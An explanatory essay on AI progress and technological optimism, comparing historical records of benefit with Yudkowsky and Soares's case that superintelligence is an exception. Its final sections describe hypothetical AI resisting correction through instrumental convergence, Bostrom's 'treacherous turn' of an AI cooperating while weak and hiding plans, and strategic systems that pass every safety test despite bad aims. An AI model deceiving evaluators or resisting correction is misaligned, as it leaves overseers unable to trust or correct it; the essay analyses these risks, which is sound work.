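# Will AI Keep Improving or End Abruptly? AI Progress and the Case for Technological Optimism

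## Two kinds of improvement and three ways they could end

Technological optimism is the view that new technology has been good for people on balance and can be expected to remain so. The past two centuries support this view. Most of the world's people came to live longer, richer and safer lives, and much of that improvement came from new technology. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that perform tasks which would otherwise require a human mind, is a recent addition to these technologies, and it is improving fast. A technological optimist would therefore expect AI to make people's lives better too.

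In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks, "Is artificial intelligence normal?" Some people who welcome almost every other technology answer no. They think AI could keep improving and bringing benefits until a disaster that nobody could have predicted from the earlier record. Others expect AI to develop much as electricity or the internet did, and a third group suspects that its improvement will soon slow down on its own. These groups often misunderstand one another, partly because "improvement" can mean two different things.

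### Capability and benefit

The capability trend is the rise over time in what AI systems can do. One widely used measure comes from the evaluation organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). Its researchers record how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimate the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length is the system's time horizon. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

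The benefit trend is the improvement in people's lives over time due to technology. The usual evidence for it is life expectancy, real income and deaths from infectious disease. Each is an imperfect measure, because using it requires working out how much of the change technology caused.

Gains in capability do not automatically bring gains in benefit. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had used information that would come too late to help on a ward.

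The gap can also last for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification, in which electric dynamos were common in industry but had no visible effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up from September 2025, describes a "long causal chain" from capability to effects on society. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change around it.

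AI may be somewhere along that chain now. A panel of experts at Stanford, which assesses the field every five years, concluded in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel found that powerful general-purpose tools had become part of everyday life since 2021, but that their economic effect did not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. The benefit could still turn out to be large, as it did with electricity, or small.

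### Levelling off, deliberate halt and catastrophe

Improvement can end with a levelling off, in which progress slows or stops but people keep what they have gained. Airliners cruise at about the speed they reached in the 1960s, and passengers still cross the Atlantic in hours. It can end with a deliberate halt, when people choose to slow or stop it. Germany shut its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023 because its parliament had voted to give up nuclear power. Or it can end in catastrophe, when people lose past gains or, in the extreme case, humanity goes extinct. The potato fed a growing Irish population for generations, until blight struck the crop in 1845 and about a million people died in the famine that followed.

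Real endings do not always fit one category. Nicholas Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) uses the American Moon programme to show how a plateau can arrive. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958. That share grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Within another five years it had halved, and it never recovered. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and by 2025 nobody had done so again. This looks like a plateau, and the world kept its satellites. But legislators chose the cuts, so it was also partly a deliberate halt, even if few of them meant to end human travel beyond Earth's orbit.

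The endings also affect the two trends differently. If AI capability levelled off tomorrow, the benefit trend could keep rising for years as hospitals, schools and firms learned to use the systems they already had. People who call for a deliberate halt want to interrupt the capability trend to protect the benefit trend. A catastrophe would end the benefit trend, but AI systems could keep becoming more capable during and after it, so the answers to "Will AI keep improving?" and "Will it end badly?" could both be yes.

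### Why the argument for catastrophe needs progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known proponents of the view that AI is a deadly exception among technologies. They summarise their case in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that researchers trying to build AI far smarter than any human will probably succeed at some point, that current methods give people very little ability to choose what future such systems would steer towards, and that most possible futures are bad for humans.

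The second step of that argument is a forecast about capability. It requires progress to continue as far as superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. If the capability trend flattened well short of that point, the later steps would have nothing to work on. So a person who doubts that AI will get much better and a person who fears extinction already disagree about the first trend, before either has said anything about whether the results will be good. (Smaller catastrophes ask for less. People could do serious harm with systems no more capable than those of 2026.)

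The most hopeful forecasts, such as AI curing most diseases, depend on capabilities continuing to improve just as much as Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast does. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the question of whether AI will transform society "analytically prior" to the question of whether the transformation will help or harm. They group participants in the debate by their answer to the first question. "Transformationalists" expect either salvation or ruin, and "skeptics" doubt that AI will bring either.

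### Sudden and unforeseen

An ending can be sudden without being unforeseen, or the reverse, though people who fear an abrupt end to AI progress often describe it as both. The last German reactors stopped producing electricity within a single day, on a date that everyone knew beforehand. NASA's budget share shrank over several years, and in Carlini's view an intelligent observer in the mid-1960s could not have known that it would.

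Whether an end is foreseen also depends on whose knowledge we consider. A turkey that a farmer feeds every day has no reason in its own experience to expect slaughter, but the farmer planned the date months ago. In contrast, nobody foresaw the asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs, because no creature then alive could have tracked it.

An AI catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would differ from the asteroid in this respect, since they and others have predicted it in print. The record of past benefits might contain no hint of it, but looking at how the systems work, or at what their builders were attempting, might give someone grounds to expect it. The dispute is about whether those grounds are good. The absence of a dip in the benefit trend does not settle it, because on Yudkowsky and Soares's account there would be no dip until the end.

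### Choosing past cases and counting the odds

Judging AI by the record of past technologies requires choosing which ones to compare it with. The set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case is called a reference class, and the estimate can depend heavily on which cases are included. Suppose a historian lists 200 major inventions and rates 190 of them as good on balance. If a new invention is typical of that list, it has a 95% chance of turning out well. If the historian instead compares it with only the ten inventions on the list that could destroy a city, five of which were rated good, the estimate falls to 50%, even though the historian has learned nothing more about the new invention.

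Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect reject this comparison because other technologies do not think for themselves, plot to escape or build more powerful technology. In October 2026, Ezra Klein and Narayanan discussed whether AI is similar enough to past technological revolutions for people to use them as a guide, in The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

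A second tool is the hazard rate, the chance that something still going will end in a given year. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of lasting ten years is about 90%, and the chance of lasting seventy is about 50%. Out of a hundred arrangements with that hazard rate, about fifty would still be going after seventy years, and each of those would face the same 1% chance of ending in the next year. A long good record is therefore evidence against a high hazard rate, but much weaker evidence against a low one.

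This arithmetic assumes that the hazard rate stays the same, which is often false. A man of eighty is more likely to die in the next year than he was at thirty, despite his longer record of survival. The assumption is doubtful for AI because the systems of 2030 will differ from those behind the record up to 2026. The hazard could rise as AI becomes more capable, or fall as people get better at making it safe.

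### Exponential growth and the sigmoid

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly exponential, passes a turning point and then flattens out. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the total number of cases in an epidemic as the classic example.

Suppose that one person in a town of 1,000 catches an infection and that cases at first double every day. Under pure exponential growth there would be 32 cases after five days, 1,024 after ten and 32,768 after fifteen, which is far more people than the town has. In reality the infection runs short of people to infect. The simplest way to describe this is to reduce the growth rate in proportion to the share of the town that has already fallen ill, which gives a logistic curve:

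cases after *t* days = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ)

The curve gives 31 cases after five days, 506 after ten and 970 after fifteen. The turning point, where growth begins to slow, comes at 500 cases, on about the tenth day.

On the fifth day the two curves differ by one case. Only 3% of the town has been ill, so the shortage of new people to infect has slowed the growth by only 3%, and a few missed diagnoses would hide that. An observer also couldn't tell how large the town was, since in a town of 10,000 the count would be 32. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports more generally that forecasts from fitted sigmoids tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the turning point. Alexander grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but objects to treating this as a reason to expect the flattening soon.

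Fisher and Severini recount the inventor Ray Kurzweil's theory that each technology follows its own S-curve and levels off, but overall progress stays exponential because a succession of technologies build on one another. If Kurzweil is right, AI could keep improving even after one method of building it plateaus, though the theory does not guarantee that the next method will arrive on time.

### Four positions

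The table sets four well-known positions against the two questions.

| Position | Held by | Will capability keep rising? | Will the results be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues the record of progress | Andreessen | Yes, with no upper bound | Yes |
| AI is the exception | Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, to superintelligence, unless people stop it | No, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods |
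| AI is a normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, and quickly | Mixed and gradual, depending on institutions |
| AI is nearing a plateau | Ge and colleagues | Plausibly not for much longer | They take no position |

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) describes technology and markets as an upward spiral that never ends. The last row is based on *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fits a sigmoid to METR's data and presents an early plateau as a serious possibility, not a firm forecast.

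Readers often place Narayanan and Kapoor in that last row, but the two have objected. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if capability advances quickly, and they wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani proposed a different chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). It places people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between capability and effect. Many heads of AI companies fall in the same quadrant as some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles.

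## The record of technological progress and the case for optimism

Over 40% of children born in 1800 died before their fifth birthday. The share who died that young fell to nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024, the lowest ever. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, attribute the decline to science, sanitation and economic growth. Vaccines alone saved an estimated 154 million lives in fifty years. The oldest figures are reconstructions by statisticians who often had only records of deaths in infancy and had to estimate the rest, according to Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate*. Errors in those estimates could not account for such a large fall.

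Average global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. It rose for adults as well as children. Large setbacks interrupted the rise, including the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, the HIV/AIDS epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa and the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that life expectancy fell from 73.4 years in 2019 to 71.5 in 2021, then recovered to 73.3 by 2023, as reported in Naharnet's *Life expectancy almost back to pre-Covid levels, says WHO* (2026). The number of years people live in good health has recovered more slowly.

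Income estimates that reach back this far are rougher. Output per person rose roughly fourteenfold between 1820 and 2018, according to the Maddison Project, a database of historical national accounts. The economic historian Michail Moatsos calculated that the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty, unable to afford basic food, heating and shelter, fell from about three quarters to about a tenth over the same period. The World Bank, which sets its poverty line at $3 a day, also put the share at about a tenth in 2025. Extreme poverty rose in 2020 for the first time in more than twenty years.

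Progress on child deaths has slowed too. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, and the pace of decline has dropped by more than 60% since 2015, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that deaths would rise to 4.8 million in 2025, but the foundation uses different estimates, so this total can't be compared directly with WHO's. Later projections cited by Parrou and Kraus, which account for deep cuts to health aid, show deaths barely falling.

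This slowdown has occurred even though the necessary inventions exist. One child in 400 dies before age five in Norway and about one in ten in Chad, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Rwanda cut its child death rate by 80% after 2000 and trained 58,000 community health workers to treat children in their own villages. The benefit trend can therefore stall for lack of money and staff.

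### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known test of technological optimism is a bet on metal prices. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, thought a growing population would make natural resources scarcer and more expensive. Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought shortages would be temporary and prices would end up lower than before. In 1980 Simon invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose ten years and five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

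The two sides worked out how much metal $1,000 would buy in 1980, with $200 for each of the five. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it. Simon was taking the bigger risk, because a price can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. The world gained more than 800 million people over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which implies that the real price of the basket had fallen by about 58%. (HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, which describes the terms of the bet, gives a fall of 36%, but that does not fit the size of the cheque.)

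Simon might have lost the bet in another decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed it for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, using American price records. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich, and the ten years to 2008 were the best.

Those 99 periods overlap, so a single boom in metal prices counts in many of them. McClintick and Emmett, whom Kiel and colleagues cite, had earlier compared the ten separate decades of the twentieth century. They found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, and would also have won a bet on the whole century.

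HumanProgress replied to Kiel and colleagues by pricing the metals in hours of work. Between 1900 and 2019, the dollar price of the basket rose about 30-fold, but the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers rose about 236-fold, so an hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal in 2019 as in 1900. Measured this way, Simon wins only 54.2% of the ten-year periods. This measure also tracks affordability rather than scarcity. If a metal became harder to find but workers grew productive enough, they could still afford more of it, and their living standards would improve even though the metal was scarcer.

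The bet tested a forecast about five prices over one decade. Scarcity is only one influence on such prices, and Kiel and colleagues also list recessions, cartels and speculation. For example, an international agreement had propped up the price of tin until it collapsed in 1985. The collapse helped Simon, though it did not make tin any less scarce. According to Econlib's *A longer term Simon Ehrlich bet*, Simon knew that chance played a part and always admitted that he could lose.

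Ehrlich said the result meant nothing. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows reported that he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says that all is going well as he passes the 10th floor. Ehrlich worried more about the planet's declining ability to absorb the effects of human activity. Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* lists a new set of bets that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon. One was that the air would contain more carbon dioxide in 2004 than in 1994.

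Simon refused and said he would rather bet directly on how well people's lives were going. He compared Ehrlich's offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' times. Over those ten years, both carbon dioxide and world life expectancy rose, so each man could have won the kind of bet he preferred.

### Alarms that proved false

Before he lost the bet, Ehrlich had already been wrong about something more important. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. That famine didn't happen, partly because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain. Demsas (2026) points out in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the alarm itself harmed people. Ehrlich wanted the United States to support compulsory sterilisation in India. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian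 government sterilised more than eight million people, and sometimes required the operation for a ration card.

Another population forecast, whose date has now passed, put doomsday on Friday 13 November 2026. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published it in *Science* in 1960, as DeGeurin (2026) recounts in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Unlike most people who worried about population, von Foerster assumed that human ingenuity would keep everyone fed. He thought the danger was that the population would grow until people were "squeezed to death".

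The forecast came from a formula that von Foerster's team fitted to about two thousand years of population estimates:

world population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is almost the same as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday. This growth is faster than exponential because the growth rate rises with the population, and the formula gives infinity at doomsday. It gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, fairly close to the real figure of 6.1 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen as people had fewer children. In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people, and many governments worry about having too few births.

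Von Foerster's mistake is a problem for both pessimists and optimists. He wrongly predicted the end of the world by extending a trend with a very long record. An optimist who expects life expectancy to keep rising only because it has risen since 1900 is using the same method on a shorter record.

Ben Landau-Taylor collects many more such alarms in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium. After the First World War, many politicians and authors expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that aerial bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared that radioactive fallout would spread worldwide, that metals and fuels would run out, and that pollution would make the planet uninhabitable. In Landau-Taylor's account, intellectuals first describe something that could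 destroy civilisation in principle. Some of them then argue publicly, but more loosely, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years most people lose interest.

Landau-Taylor's list of failed predictions is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who gives a date for the end of the world, but it is much weaker evidence that the world will not end. Any civilisation that survives to make such a list will find that all its past predictions of extinction were false, whether the danger was tiny or large. The list is also one-sided in places, and few climate scientists would accept its brisk treatment of global warming. Landau-Taylor grants that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

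### Reasons to expect progress to continue

A long record of progress is more convincing if we can explain what produced it and why the same causes should continue to work. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Simon argues that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it, search for new supplies, recycle it and invent substitutes. Many who try will fail and lose money, but some will succeed, and their solutions remain after the shortage has passed. In a passage quoted in Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?*, Simon therefore expected people to end up better off than if the shortage had never happened.

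Telephone companies, for example, once needed enormous amounts of copper for their cables. Engineers then learned to send calls as light through glass fibres, which can carry far more calls than copper wire and are made mostly from silica, one of the most common materials on Earth.

A second reason is that many people can use an idea at once without using it up, a point that the economist Paul Romer built into a theory of economic growth in 1990. A sachet of rehydration salts can treat one child with diarrhoea, but every clinic in the world can use the recipe. If a country's population grows tenfold and the share of people who invent things stays the same, each person has a tenth as much land and copper but can use ten times as many new inventions. Simon therefore regarded additional people as a resource, unlike Ehrlich, who saw them only as consumers.

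In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more generally that the only obstacle to any improvement the laws of nature allow is not knowing how to achieve it. People gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then looking for what is wrong with them. Progress can therefore continue without limit in a society that lets people criticise ideas and discard the bad ones, though Deutsch does not promise that it will. Ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence both had such a culture of criticism and lost it. Deutsch also thinks a civilisation can die because it did not learn what it needed to soon enough.

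Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* draws on both Simon and Deutsch but is much more confident. Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem, just as the Green Revolution solved hunger and indoor heating solved cold. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to everyone else. He applies this case to AI, reasoning that because AI could save lives, slowing it down would cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

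ralphburton1, in *Marc Andreessen's Turkey-Optimist Manifesto*, objects that this is how a turkey reasons when it trusts the farmer because of all its past meals. The printing press, penicillin and AI have a label in common, the blogger argues, but no shared mechanism that would make the next invention turn out well. That goes too far, because Simon, Romer and Deutsch each describe a mechanism that many inventions share. The trouble is that these are mechanisms for solving problems. They give no upper limit on how much damage a new problem can do before somebody solves it.

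The philosopher John Danaher reached a more cautious conclusion in *Techno-optimism* (2022). He defines techno-optimism as the belief that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. He considers the objection, among others, that people get used to each improvement and soon want another, so they may end up no more satisfied. He concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, but that a modest form may be defensible, in which good results depend on what people choose to do with technology.

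### Harmful technologies and how people corrected them

Some inventions did serious harm. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned about the exhaust fumes the following year. Children who breathed the fumes took in lead, which damages the developing brain. The United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

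Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. They were much safer in the home than the poisonous or flammable gases they replaced. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to restrict CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

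Efforts to eliminate chemical weapons have been less successful. Gas killed around 90,000 people in the First World War. Governments banned its use in war in 1925 and agreed in 1993 to ban production and possession, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. Yet in 2013 Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with the nerve gas sarin. No substitute makes these weapons obsolete, and chemists still know how to make them, so the ban works only as long as governments enforce it.

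An optimist can reply that people recognised all three mistakes and largely corrected them without giving up cars or refrigerators. This is a strong reply, but it also complicates the history of false alarms, because an alarm that people act on can look false afterwards. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed prophecies, but notes that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s.

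However, not all three corrections happened the way Simon described. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, which gives people a reason to look for alternatives. But nobody owns or sells the ozone layer, and its thinning did not make CFCs more expensive. Scientists had to discover the damage and governments had to act on it. Ehrlich's worry about the planet's ability to absorb human impacts concerned problems of this kind, which the bet on metals could not test.

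### Surviving the mistake

The reply also depends on people being alive to correct the error. Suppose a society tries a hundred inventions, finds that five are harmful and abandons them. It keeps 95 good ones and is probably much better off than if it had tried none. Now suppose that one of the five kills everybody. The other 99 no longer matter, because nobody is left to enjoy the good inventions or abandon the bad ones. Less extreme disasters can also prevent correction, for instance by destroying the institutions needed to carry it out.

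The history of CFCs could have come closer to this. Manufacturers chose chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen considered what would have happened if industry had instead developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. He concluded that the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists were prepared for it.

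People can sometimes correct a mistake before it causes its worst damage. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, because officials took Molina and Rowland's calculations seriously. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose ideas Deutsch builds on, said that criticism lets our theories die in our place. If people can do this reliably for the most dangerous inventions, error correction works even where trial and error would be fatal. But they must then act on an argument before seeing the disaster, and false alarms like Ehrlich's have given them reasons to distrust such arguments.

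The physicist Michael Nielsen, who once worked on AI and came to doubt whether that was wise, has tried to develop an optimism that accounts for the dangers of technology. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether scientists will one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but a few decades before Hiroshima, almost nobody suspected that bringing two inert lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

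Nielsen acknowledges that over the past four centuries technology has given individuals much more power to do harm, yet most people have become much safer. He attributes this to what he calls the supply of safety, which includes laws, institutions and habits of cooperation. Societies can supply too little safety, and markets will not provide some kinds of it. Nielsen compares foolish optimists, who deny the danger, to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carry on as if nothing were wrong. Wise optimists, in his terms, accept that the danger may be real and work to increase safety along with technological power.

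Nielsen also explains why it is hard to argue convincingly about such dangers. The most persuasive case would be a detailed description of how to cause a catastrophe, which responsible people are reluctant to write. If an argument were strong enough, people would probably act on it and prevent the disaster, so its prediction would not come true.

Nielsen expects that scientists will eventually find recipes for ruin if present institutions continue, but admits that this is an intuition and does not argue for it in detail. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do, because their training gives them a stronger sense of how much undiscovered power the physical world contains. He considers the question urgent because superintelligence may speed up discovery. Otherwise, he says, he would probably leave the problem to future generations.

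## The argument that superintelligence is an exception

Nielsen treats superintelligence as one case of a recurring problem that also arises in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as almost the only case. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they call themselves much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, biotechnology, nanotechnology and new medicines, and somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They expect social and technological progress to keep making life better if humanity avoids wiping itself out, but they call smarter-than-human AI "a special case".

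Yudkowsky and Soares share much of the optimists' outlook but still expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their view. They need reasons that apply to AI and to very little else. If they disliked every new technology, others could discount their opinion of AI.

### The premises

Their short summary of the argument has three steps. It also relies on two further claims, listed here as the fourth and fifth:

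1. Researchers will probably build a superintelligence at some point.
2. With anything like current methods, they will have little control over its aims.
3. Most of the futures it could steer towards are bad for people.
4. A superintelligence would get its way even if people opposed it.
5. People would have no chance to correct the mistake and try again.

There are two main reasons to doubt that developers can choose an AI's aims. First, people find it hard to state what they want. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. Second, developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, but they cannot tell from a high score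 what the system would pursue in a situation unlike its training.

To explain why most aims would be bad for people, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Inventing hundreds of stories that end this way would not make the prediction any likelier. The outcome is so specific that it will happen only if a powerful force aims for it. They think a future in which a superintelligence keeps humans alive and flourishing is similarly specific. But the comparison depends on the claim that developers have little control. Developers are aiming for a future with people in it, and if they can aim even fairly well, the comparison is weak.

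An AI could be dangerous without hating people. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gains more resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. An AI with a mistaken goal would therefore tend to resist people who tried to correct it. Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence would exceed people in planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in computer systems, so it would probably anticipate their attempts to regain control. An AI might also reach that level quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving itself with each round of improvement.

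### One try

The usual case for optimism relies on people finding and fixing their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would fail once an AI could kill everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page from their book's online companion, they divide AI development into the periods before and after that point. They argue that developers have to do all their testing in the first period, but the AI has to be safe in the second, in conditions that nobody has been able to test.

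An AI's good behavior while people can still stop it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Suppose you want to test your colleague Bob before making him dictator of your country. You make him mock dictator of your town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople were watching him and could have thrown him out, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real chance to seize power, but an AI they can trick is weaker than the one they are worried about, and may behave differently. Even an excellent scientific theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed test after test, and there were few signs that it would fail at very high speeds, one of which was a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

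Yudkowsky develops the point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He compares the problem to building space probes, which nobody can reach to repair. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, had planned for this by designing the lander to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the radio link they needed to fix the mistake, and they never regained contact.

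NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel vapours leaked and built up in its pipes during eleven months in space, then exploded. Its engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, but they could not reproduce those eleven months on Earth.

Critics object that AI developers get many tries, because they build and correct a long series of weaker systems first. Yudkowsky answers with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 based on lessons from the First World War. French soldiers could learn from losing small fights, but France could lose the war only once. In 1940 German troops came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

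These stories show that careful people often fail at projects that allow only one try, but they don't show that AI is such a project. If AI systems gained power gradually, one of them might do serious harm while people could still stop it, and developers could learn from the damage. Yudkowsky replies that the German army also arrived gradually, one battalion after another. Gradual progress therefore helps only if it is slow enough for people to notice the problem, understand it and act. Some first tries also succeed, such as Viking 1, which worked on Mars for six years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can get such things right when they have a solid theory of what they are building, but they think AI developers have no such theory.

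The argument does not require alignment to be extremely hard. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* supposes that alignment, the task of giving an AI the aims its developers intend, is no harder than a problem inventors did solve. When they got a steam engine wrong, it broke or at worst killed the driver, and other people could still add the brakes. With superintelligence, as Yudkowsky put it in *AGI Ruin*, "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

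### The treacherous turn

Tests on weaker systems might also give false reassurance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this could happen in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines a period in which AI systems drive vehicles and control military drones, and investigators blame some fatal accidents on the machines' poor judgement. Engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Anyone who still warns of disaster has to argue against this trend, a history of false alarms and a large, profitable industry. A research group then builds a more general AI, tests it carefully in isolation, finds it cooperative and lets it out.

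Bostrom calls what happens next the "treacherous turn". An AI with bad aims cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough not to need to cooperate, it turns on people without warning. Everyone read the earlier trend correctly, but then the relationship between intelligence and safety reversed. The turkey judged the farmer by real meals, whereas this AI would choose its behaviour partly for its effect on whoever was judging it.

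The turn can happen even if the AI is not deceptive at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose aim is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning the sponsor money. It gets better at both as it becomes smarter, and its test results at this stage are genuine. Eventually it becomes smart enough to see that it could achieve the same aim more reliably by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If it could not yet overcome resistance, it might hide the idea until it could.

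### Ten passed tests

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such tests should reassure us. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system has bad aims. It then takes ten safety tests and passes them all. A system with good aims, which we can call sound, passes each test with probability 0.95, because it sometimes makes an innocent mistake. Let *b* be the probability that a bad system passes each test, and treat the tests as independent. After ten passes,

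chance that the system is bad = (0.1 × *b*¹⁰) / (0.1 × *b*¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰)

Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are sound and 100 are bad. About 539 of the sound ones pass all ten tests. The number of bad ones that also pass depends on how well they can appear sound.

| Type of bad system | Chance of passing each test | Bad systems that pass all ten, out of 100 | Chance that a system which passed all ten is bad |
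|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1% |
| Careful but imperfect | 0.9 | 35 | 6% |
| Passes as often as a sound system | 0.95 | 60 | 10% |
| Strategic, always passes | 1 | 100 | 16% |

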